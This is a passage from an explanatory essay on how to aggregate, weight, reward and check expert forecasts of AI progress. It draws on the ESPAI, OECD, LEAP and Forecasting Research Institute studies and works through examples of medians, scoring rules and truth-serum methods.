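Medians avoid this problem, and they give the same result whether they are taken over probabilities or over years. If more than half of the curves have reached 50% by 2073, the median probability for 2073 is at least 50%, and the median year for reaching 50% is 2073 or earlier.

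Suppose three experts give a capability a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of existing by 2035. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%. For 2080, they give 20%, 95% and 99%, so the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower than the mean and finishes higher, which makes the group look more certain about the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations that ESPAI asks about.

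He prefers medians and pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL. The table compares the results of this approach with those of the original method, as he reconstructed it. In his reconstruction, the 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published date of 2116.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
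| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The effects of pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers and of using the median partly cancel out. In 2110, the mean curves stand at 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so their equally weighted mean would be 65%. Pooling alone would therefore push the 80% date well beyond 2110 and move the 50% date from 2047 to some time between 2051 and 2110. Using the median brings the 80% date back to 2103.

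Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, even though using it changes the numbers a lot. He chose it mainly because it works in both directions. The median is unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it did over FAOL by 2080 and by 2100. If 51 of 100 experts say nearly 0% and 49 say nearly 100%, the median is nearly 0%. If two of the 51 switch to nearly 100%, the median does too, while the mean moves by only two points.

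Another well-known method is the geometric mean of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The organisers multiply the *n* experts' odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability. Suppose two experts say 1% and 10%, which correspond to odds of 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of 1/99 × 1/9 is 0.0335, which converts to a probability of 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

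If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is useful if she has good reason to say one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, but not if she typed a very small number just to express doubt.

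This method does not work directly on ESPAI's answers because many of them are 0% or 100%. A single 0% brings the combined estimate down to zero, and if another answer is 100%, the result is undefined. Replacing every figure below 1% with 1% and every figure above 99% with 99% would avoid this, but the result would depend heavily on the choice of limits. Adamczewski found that ESPAI's ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean with limits of 10% and 90%. He considers such limits too severe because ESPAI asks people when the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

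The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds can't combine the experts' evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each makes a separate discovery and moves to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the discoveries are independent, someone who knew about both could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. All three methods give 80%. Nobody could reach 94% unless the experts talked to each other or wrote down their reasons.

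### Whether to pool HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski argues for pooling mainly on practical grounds, since most readers will remember one date and can choose the one they like if the researchers publish two. The two questions are also, in principle, about nearly the same event. ESPAI already combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, despite a 17-year gap between them for HLMI, so it would be inconsistent for its researchers to object to averaging over differences in wording.

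The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions use the same definition, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are defined differently. If respondents took them to mean different events, as Grace and colleagues think possible, a date pooled from both sets of answers doesn't estimate when either event will happen. The weights are also arbitrary. Adamczewski gives each question half the weight, but counting every answer once would give HLMI 69%, because 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

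According to Portfolio, the 2024 results are still reported separately. This seems better, because a single date of 2073 would hide the gap between them, which shows how unsettled the forecasts are. A pooled figure could still be useful alongside the two separate results, which Adamczewski agrees should remain available.

### Showing how much experts disagree

Adamczewski is most confident that ESPAI's charts should show the middle half of respondents, a change that wouldn't affect the dates. In his pooled analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048 and a quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from respondents answering differently worded versions of the question.

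The published charts show a narrow 95% confidence interval around the average curve and a random sample of individual curves. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of people like its respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Grace and colleagues explain that the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their forecasts had converged.

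Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023, ESPAI asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Yet among other respondents, who estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

Experts on LEAP's panel can disagree just as widely. Sarma and colleagues cite its question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

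A chart can also show a range that doesn't measure disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast outcomes such as GDP growth. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reproduces a chart whose shaded band runs from the median of the participants' 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th percentiles. The band shows how unsure a typical participant is. If five experts each gave a narrow range, the band would be narrow even if no two ranges overlapped.

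Karger and colleagues also split the variation in experts' forecasts by source. Most of it came from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. An average of the growth forecasts would not show this, so a ministry that saw only the average might spend money on the wrong question when trying to improve the forecasts.

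### Giving better experts more weight

All the averages so far treat experts equally, but Cooke's classical method gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know. For each seed question, an expert typically gives a median, a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below her low value, nine between her low value and her median, nine between her median and her high value, and one above her high value.

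The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the real expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that they are almost uninformative. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a set limit. The table shows three invented experts.

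| Expert's ranges | True values below / lower part / upper part / above | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 / 9 / 9 / 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Narrower | 2 / 8 / 8 / 2 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Very narrow | 6 / 4 / 4 / 6 | 0.000001 | 3.0 | 0% |

The expert with very narrow ranges gives the most precise answers, but her ranges miss the true value far too often. The expert with moderately narrow ranges gets the most weight because she is both fairly precise and reasonably well calibrated.

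Luck can affect the weights considerably. Where just two true values fall relative to an expert's estimates can make the difference between a calibration score of 1.00 and one of 0.62, and many studies could not find even 20 good seed questions. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain. Two of those colleagues, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are worthwhile.

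Good seed questions are particularly hard to find for AI. The organisers must know the answer while the experts do not, but AI researchers follow benchmark results closely and can look up any they have forgotten. One solution is to run an unpublished test. In 2023, the OECD had researchers test the language model GPT-3.5 on 16 PISA science questions that its experts had already rated. Results like these could provide the answers to seed questions, but the experts would need to be rating that particular model, and the OECD had asked them about a system that a team could build.

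Sixteen questions put to one model provide less evidence of an expert's accuracy than 16 separate tests, because an expert who underestimates how well the model reads will probably be wrong about many of the questions at once. Organisers have to wait to learn whether forecasts were right, and by then the techniques the experts understood may be out of date. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default, although they give a careless answer as much influence as a careful one.

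### How many experts are enough

The OECD compared its regular panel with a larger group on the PISA science questions and concluded that more experts "do not add value to the results".

This comparison cannot show much, because one group had only 12 people and the other had 33. The regular panel was roughly 8 points more confident in AI overall. In the OECD's literacy and science assessments, the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was between 14.5 and 17.3 points. If it was about 16 in both groups, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 19. The two groups may hold the same views, or the regular panel may be much more optimistic. The cost of recruiting the larger group was a better reason to keep using a small one.

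There is also a theoretical reason why extra experts may add little. Experts read the same papers and use the same systems, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error and *ρ* the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the average error of *n* experts is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding experts shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The table shows the variance of the average as a share of one expert's variance.

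| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 33 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A panel of 1,000 experts would be far more accurate than a panel of 11 if their errors were independent, but the gain is much smaller when their errors are correlated. If each expert's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between errors is 0.3, going from 11 experts to 1,000 cuts the variance of the panel's average only from 0.36 to 0.30. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by about 9%. Even an unlimited number of such experts would be no more accurate than three or four independent ones.

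Nobody knows the correlation for AI experts, since measuring it would take many questions with known answers. But the formula suggests that organisers of small panels should look for people who think differently from one another. The combined estimate from eleven experts with a correlation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.27, which is lower than the variance from 1,000 experts with a correlation of 0.3. The OECD's reliance on referrals may have kept the correlation high, in which case its two groups could agree closely and both be wrong.

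Large surveys have other uses, such as describing what AI researchers in general believe and comparing question wordings. However, a narrow confidence interval around the respondents' average opinion does not measure the errors they share.

### Measuring agreement

For its literacy and numeracy results, the OECD used a majority vote instead of averaging the ratings. It counted a question as one that AI could answer if more than half of the experts said so, and left out questions without a majority. The result is a share of questions, which readers can compare with a human test score. The OECD also considered a stricter rule of two-thirds.

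A majority vote doesn't show how close the experts were to a tie. If six experts rate a question at 75% and five rate it at 0%, the majority view is that AI can answer it, but the average confidence is only 41%. AI's numeracy appeared to decline after 2016, by 16 percentage points at difficulty level 3 and 35 points at level 4 and above, but this decline often depended on single votes.

Readers could have seen this from measures of spread. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings in numeracy was 22 points in 2016, 35 in 2021 and 24 among the four specialists in 2022, far more than in literacy or science. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers, is less sensitive to one or two extreme answers. It was 51 points on LEAP's mathematics question.

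Another measure, kappa, allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. If *Pₒ* is the share of questions on which two experts agree and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Suppose two experts each answer Yes to 90 of 100 questions and agree on 84. They would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.11. Baret and colleagues report that kappa was generally low in the OECD's studies. When nearly all the answers are Yes, kappa can be low even if the experts hold much the same view, so it is best read alongside the other measures. In numeracy, the large standard deviations suggest a real division in the ratings.

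The discussions gave a different impression, and Baret and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed in most cases once they took the comments into account. The experts had read the task differently, and each had relied on the benchmark results they happened to know. In a meeting, they could tell one another about results from other fields.

The experts gave only one rating per numeracy question, so they had no way to say that a specialised system could answer it but a general one could not. The OECD could have asked for a rating for each type of system and measured agreement on the two ratings separately.

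General statements are also easier to agree on than numbers. In 2016, the experts agreed that AI had difficulty with questions combining text and images, and that developers might tune a system so closely to the test that it failed on anything else. Both points are useful to a ministry, but it can't work out from them how many of the 56 numeracy questions AI could answer.

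## Rewarding accurate answers

ESPAI's respondents could claim $50 however carefully they estimated when machines could do every job. According to *About the Forecasting Panel*, the Social Science Prediction Platform pays its panel members $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of its surveys. These payments reward people for answering but give them no financial reason to be accurate.

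LEAP pays for both answering and accuracy. Murphy and colleagues give experts a flat $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or $166.67 per survey. The median expert takes 44 minutes, which works out to as much as $227 an hour. This is more than ESPAI paid, so LEAP doesn't have to rely on its members' interest alone. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey, and members of the public receive $8. LEAP also offers prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations. People and language models judge the explanations by criteria that the institute keeps secret, so that nobody can write to please the judges.

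### Why an honest probability scores best

To reward accuracy, organisers need a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, and some reasonable-looking formulas encourage people to lie. Suppose an expert believes there is a 30% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by December, and reports a probability *q*. Count the outcome as 1 if a system passes and 0 if none does. If her penalty is the distance between *q* and the outcome, she expects to lose

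0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is smallest when *q* is 0. She does best by calling the event impossible, although she gives it a 30% chance.

The Brier score squares the distance. Her expected penalty is then

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)².

The last term is zero when she reports 30% and positive otherwise, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. The same holds for any belief *p*, because her expected penalty for reporting *q* is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

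| Probability she reports | Expected penalty, distance | Expected penalty, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Brier score penalizes small departures from honesty very lightly. If an expert is paid $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, reporting 40% when she believes 30% lowers her expected payment by only $1.

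LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and other proper scoring rules for quantities. When an expert gives a figure that she thinks the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, LEAP multiplies her error by 0.75 if the figure is too high and by 0.25 if it is too low. She minimises her expected penalty by choosing a figure that she believes has a 25% chance of being too high. For a single best estimate, LEAP squares the error, so her best answer is the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

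### Prizes for the top forecaster

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the payment rises in proportion to the score. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that such payments are rare outside laboratories and that most real forecasting contests give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters.

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 30% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins $100, with ties sharing the prize. If everyone reports 30%, each gets $1. Anyone who switches to 29% will win outright if the event does not happen, which raises her expected prize to $70. Others can beat her by going lower, until nearly everyone is reporting 0%. Then someone who reports 100% will win alone if the event happens, so she can expect $30, while those at 0% can expect about 70 cents. The forecasts end up at 0% or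 100%, though every forecaster believes 30%.

Luck matters less in contests with many questions, but a forecaster who thinks she is slightly behind the leader still has a reason to gamble. Murphy and colleagues warn of this incentive when they describe LEAP's scoring. They also promise that answering a question will never reduce a panellist's chance of winning a prize, so panellists have no reason to skip hard questions.

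Organisers can keep a single prize and still reward honesty by drawing the winner at random. On a question with *n* forecasters, each forecaster starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organisers multiply this chance by one plus the other forecasters' average Brier penalty minus her own penalty. She can improve her chance only by lowering her expected penalty. But even a perfect forecaster can at most double her chance, so the incentive to work hard is weak.

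### Questions that take decades to settle

Many of the most important questions about AI concern dates decades away. At 5% interest, a promise to pay an expert $100 in 2047 is worth about $36 in 2026, and the expert may doubt that the organisation will still exist to pay. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly.

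People could still disagree about the result when a forecast's date arrives. For example, two experts could watch the same system at work in 2047 and disagree about whether it can do "every task". Other questions have no observable answer, such as how many jobs AI would have replaced under a law that no country passed. Nobody could collect a reward for having predicted extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about money would report a 0% chance of it, whatever she believed.

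### Short-term questions with fixed rules

One solution is to reward accuracy on questions that will have clear answers within a few years. LEAP's first survey asked for the highest score that any AI model would have achieved by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The question named the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, as the source of the result. It also set out what the institute would do if Epoch changed the problems, stopped reporting because models had scored above 90%, or found that the problems had leaked into training data. For instance, if Epoch replaced old problems, the institute would pay for a test on the original ones.

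Forecasters can misunderstand a question even when its rules are detailed. In its third survey, LEAP asked what percentage of instructional hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Forecasters interpreted the question in opposite ways, and Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

Short-term rewards also don't give anyone a direct incentive to forecast 2040 well. Organisers can only hope that people will take as much care over long-term questions as short-term ones. Many members of LEAP's public group already had accuracy scores from other studies, so Murphy and colleagues could check whether the more accurate members made different forecasts. They found only weak correlations between accuracy and forecasts, from −0.2 to 0.27, so giving the more accurate members extra weight would probably change the group's forecasts little. These members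 tended to expect slower progress in drug discovery and driverless taxis, but more investment in AI.

### Questions that a future panel will settle

Where no data will exist, LEAP's organisers plan to ask the panel for a "nowcast", its best estimate of the true value on the date in question. An expert forecasting today is therefore predicting the panel's answer. The method assumes that future panellists will be well informed and honest. If they follow a fashionable but mistaken view, the prize goes to the forecaster who anticipated it. Panellists who made earlier forecasts also have a small incentive to give estimates that match them.

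LEAP's first survey included a question of this kind about the state of AI at the end of 2030. It described a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant; a moderate one, in which it is an effective collaborator; and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

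When the institute published these results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the report had presented the experts' predictions of vote shares as probabilities. After further criticism, the institute corrected the wording, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

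The two statements can mean different things. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the panel to judge the outcome unanimously and correctly. Both would answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

In general, let *p* be the probability an expert gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it does not. The share she should expect is

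pa + (1 − p)b.

If *p* is 20%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, this comes to 0.18 + 0.08 = 26%. That is her best answer when the penalty is the squared error, as it is for LEAP's other estimates of this kind. If the penalty were the absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely, which also differs from her probability of 20%.

Readers can't work out the experts' average probability of rapid progress from the published 23% without knowing what the experts expected of one another. If every expert put *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, the average was about 16%. But some may have missed the reference to panellists, as the first version of the report did, and given their own probability. The correction therefore describes the question accurately but doesn't establish what respondents meant.

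The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's opinion, because it can count votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. It could have kept this advantage and also asked for each expert's own probability. The second answer would have earned no reward, but readers would have known what the experts believed.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of the problem by asking whether most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel will either reach a majority or not, so the median answer of 80% is a real probability and could be rewarded using the Brier score.

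However, the answer is still the probability that most of the panel will vote that AGI has arrived. An expert who is certain that AGI will arrive, but sees a one-in-five chance that most of the panel won't recognise it, should answer 80%. So should an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving and trusts the panel to recognise it. The institute's definition reduces the room for disagreement, but panellists would still have to judge whether a system meets it.

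The panel may not last long enough either. Murphy and colleagues planned to run LEAP for at least three years, and its first respondents were 37 years old on average. They would be about 112 in 2100, so someone would have to keep replacing them for decades to settle the question. Forecasters who think the panel will never agree could not be proved right until 2100.

### Predicting other forecasters' answers

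*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the event they are predicting. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups. They ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay more to those who come closer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, a choice on which people converge without communicating. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

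Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers could agree on one that took little thought. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who share a prize only if they all give the same number. They might all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change their answer, so the prize does not by itself encourage careful work.

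Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that Anna always works hard and that the others know it. Bob and Charlie then have to work hard to match her. But their solution also assumes that careful forecasters will all reach the same answer, and AI experts who have studied the evidence for years still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do every job.

The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. If an engineer has seen a secret test result but thinks the other group has not, she can expect a better score by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large group is therefore likely to find an obscure newspaper article, but not a test result that a company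 keeps secret.

Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that the other forecasters are too optimistic earns more by copying their optimism. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records should not expect one another to be biased. This is reasonable for forecasts of next month's oil price, because forecasters have records on such questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI 20 years ahead.

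In a second study, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters used the method to estimate how American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' recommendations converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the forecasters were trying to match each other.

### Bayesian truth serum

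Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards people for giving their own opinion even when it is unpopular. Each expert chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. In a simple version, an expert who chooses answer *k* scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ),

where *xⱼ* is the share of the group that chose answer *j*, *yⱼ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *pⱼ* is her own prediction. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is never above zero, and reaches zero only if she predicts the shares exactly.

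Suppose 30 of 100 experts say yes to a question about AI in 2040, and 70 say no. Those who say yes predict that 35% of the group will say yes, while those who say no predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 19.3% for yes and 78.4% for no. Yes is more common than predicted, so the experts who chose it each earn ln(0.30/0.193), or about 0.44. No is less common than predicted, so those who chose it each earn ln(0.70/0.784), or about −0.11.

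The people who said "no" had reason to answer honestly, even though the scoring may appear to punish them, because they did not know the result when they answered. They expected 85% to say "no" and knew that people who disagreed with them would predict a lower figure, so they thought "no" was likely to be more common than predicted. Each expert treats her own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so each expects to score best by giving it honestly.

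The argument requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, reason correctly, and make the same predictions if they hold the same opinion. Real experts may not meet these conditions. A sceptic who reads a lot of excited news about AI may believe that almost nobody shares her doubts, and that her colleagues overestimate how many people share them. She would then expect a better score for saying yes.

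Even if all the assumptions hold, the method rewards sincere opinions, which may be wrong. If every expert makes the same mistake, the scores will not reveal it. If only one of 100 experts gives the right answer and the group had predicted that two would give it, she loses points.

Choice-matching, a later method, also asks each person for an answer and a prediction of everyone's answers. Part of her score depends on how accurately other people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers. If she expects people who share her opinion to make the best predictions, she has a reason to answer honestly, so that their predictions count towards her score. Murphy and colleagues named choice-matching and reciprocal scoring as candidates for LEAP, but used neither to settle questions in the first three surveys. The institute was still running experiments to decide which method works best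 and is easiest for forecasters to understand.

### Whether rewards improve forecasts

Murphy and colleagues justify LEAP's accuracy prizes by citing a randomised experiment that Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021. In it, 1,284 people from an online survey site forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and share prices. Everyone received $5. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win another $100. In a second, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The organisers told a control group that they would not score its forecasts and would draw five winners at random.

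Both rewarded groups were more accurate than the control group. The median participant's error was about 0.19 standard deviations lower with Brier scoring and 0.18 lower with reciprocal scoring, a difference too small to distinguish the two methods. When Karger and colleagues also scored the ranges participants gave, Brier scoring did slightly better. The rewarded groups spent a median of 41 and 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group.

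The expected prize was about $1.20 per person in every group, so the amount of money cannot explain the difference. The rewarded participants may have responded to the chance of winning, or to learning that someone would check their answers. Accuracy improved even though the experiment used a top-five prize, which can encourage extreme forecasts.

These results may not apply to AI experts. The participants were members of the public answering questions about the next few weeks, and experts may already work carefully to protect their reputations. The reciprocal group also had to predict the answers of superforecasters, whose skill on short-term questions was well established. On the main measure, the 17 superforecasters in the study beat the median participant in the Brier group by 0.34 standard deviations, nearly twice the improvement from the reward.

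## How expert judgements have compared with later results

Researchers can check an assessment of current AI by giving a real system the questions that the experts rated, but they can't check a forecast until its date passes or the event happens. In most of the errors found so far, AI did more than the experts had said, or did it sooner. However, part of this pattern arises because only some judgements can be checked so far.

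### Ratings of current systems

The PISA science questions provide the best check on the OECD's ratings. In 2022, the experts' average confidence that AI could answer them was 61%. If each rating was an honest probability, the experts should have expected AI to get 61% of the questions right. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, answered 66% of the science questions and 73% of the reading questions. An OECD commentary gives GPT-3.5's scores as 65% in science and 28% in mathematics. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 85% in science and 46% in mathematics.

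A general chatbot not built for the test scored slightly higher than the experts' average rating, and its successor, GPT-4, scored 24 points above it. The experts were supposed to imagine a system that a team could build with known techniques, so their ratings should have been higher than an off-the-shelf model's score. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a system that could answer most of the questions probably existed in the year the experts gave their ratings, but few people outside the company could have tried it.

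A full check of whether the experts knew which questions AI could answer would compare ratings and results question by question, because the averages could match perfectly even if the experts were wrong about individual questions. The experts were less confident about the questions that students find harder, but a language model may fail an easy question because it depends on a diagram, or answer a hard one because the text resembles a textbook.

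In mathematics, some experts may have been too confident. In September 2022, the most optimistic of the OECD's four specialists said a team starting then could build a system for the adult numeracy test in less than a year. Six months later, GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than half of the PISA mathematics questions. The two tests differ, though, and a system built specifically for numeracy might have done much better.

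The five-year projections that the OECD's experts made in 2016 are even harder to check, because the obvious comparison is with another panel's ratings from 2021, which are also judgements. For example, anyone who had expected AI to improve at numeracy would look wrong, but only because the 2021 panel disagreed about how to interpret the task, which made AI's performance appear to decline.

### Forecasts that were too late show up first

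Suppose that in 2023 experts give each of 20 future capabilities a 15% chance of existing by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that these probabilities are exactly right. About three of the capabilities will exist by 2026. A comparison of their arrival dates with the 50% date will show three forecasts that look seven years too late and none that look too early. The forecasts that were too early will show up only after 2033, when about ten of the capabilities will still not exist.

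A fair test uses the probability that the experts gave for the date of the check. In this example, they expected 20 × 0.15 = 3 capabilities by 2026, so their forecasts would match the results if three had arrived by then. Eight would suggest that they had underestimated progress, unless a single breakthrough had produced most of the eight.

ESPAI forecasts have been both too late and too early. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could arguably do this within months of its release in November 2022. They also expected robots to be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. No robot could do this by then, and in 2023 AI Impacts was still asking when one would.

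The dates for some later forecasts have not yet arrived. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a related benchmark, RE-Bench, which consists of seven machine-learning problems such as fine-tuning the older model GPT-2. A score of 1 matches human experts, and the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, though it covered only five of the problems. AI may therefore have reached the fine-tuning milestone two or three years before 2028. The forecast could still be a good one, because about half of all events should happen before the date at which a good forecaster gives them a 50% chance.

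The largest apparent forecasting error is in mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, but if the proof holds, AI solved the problem about 28 years before the median date.

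LEAP's experts seem to have forecast this subject better. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A solution in 2026 fits that forecast, although the forecast also counts substantial help from AI, which is easier to achieve than a solution by AI alone.

Forecasts of record scores can also prove too low before they can prove too high. A record can only rise, so a score in January may already exceed a forecast for the end of December, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd, a member of LEAP's panel, published his review in October 2026, when some forecasts for that year had already proved too low but none could yet have proved too high. Surveys avoid this problem when all their questions ask about the same date and that date has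 passed.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

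| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

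Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would give a 1 in 500 chance of all four under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in large language models contributed to all four results. If they amounted to a single event, the ratio would be nearer 24.6 to 9.7, or 2.5 to 1.

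The Olympiad question also has a selection problem. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it has an answer only because AI succeeded early. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open, and the institute could not have counted the failure in the forecasters' favour.

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. This helps to explain why the experts' advantage on AI disappeared overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters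 and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The institute also found that correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so selecting the most accurate forecasters would not have favoured higher or lower risk estimates. This weakens the case for using short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, although 38 questions is a small sample for measuring a forecaster's skill.

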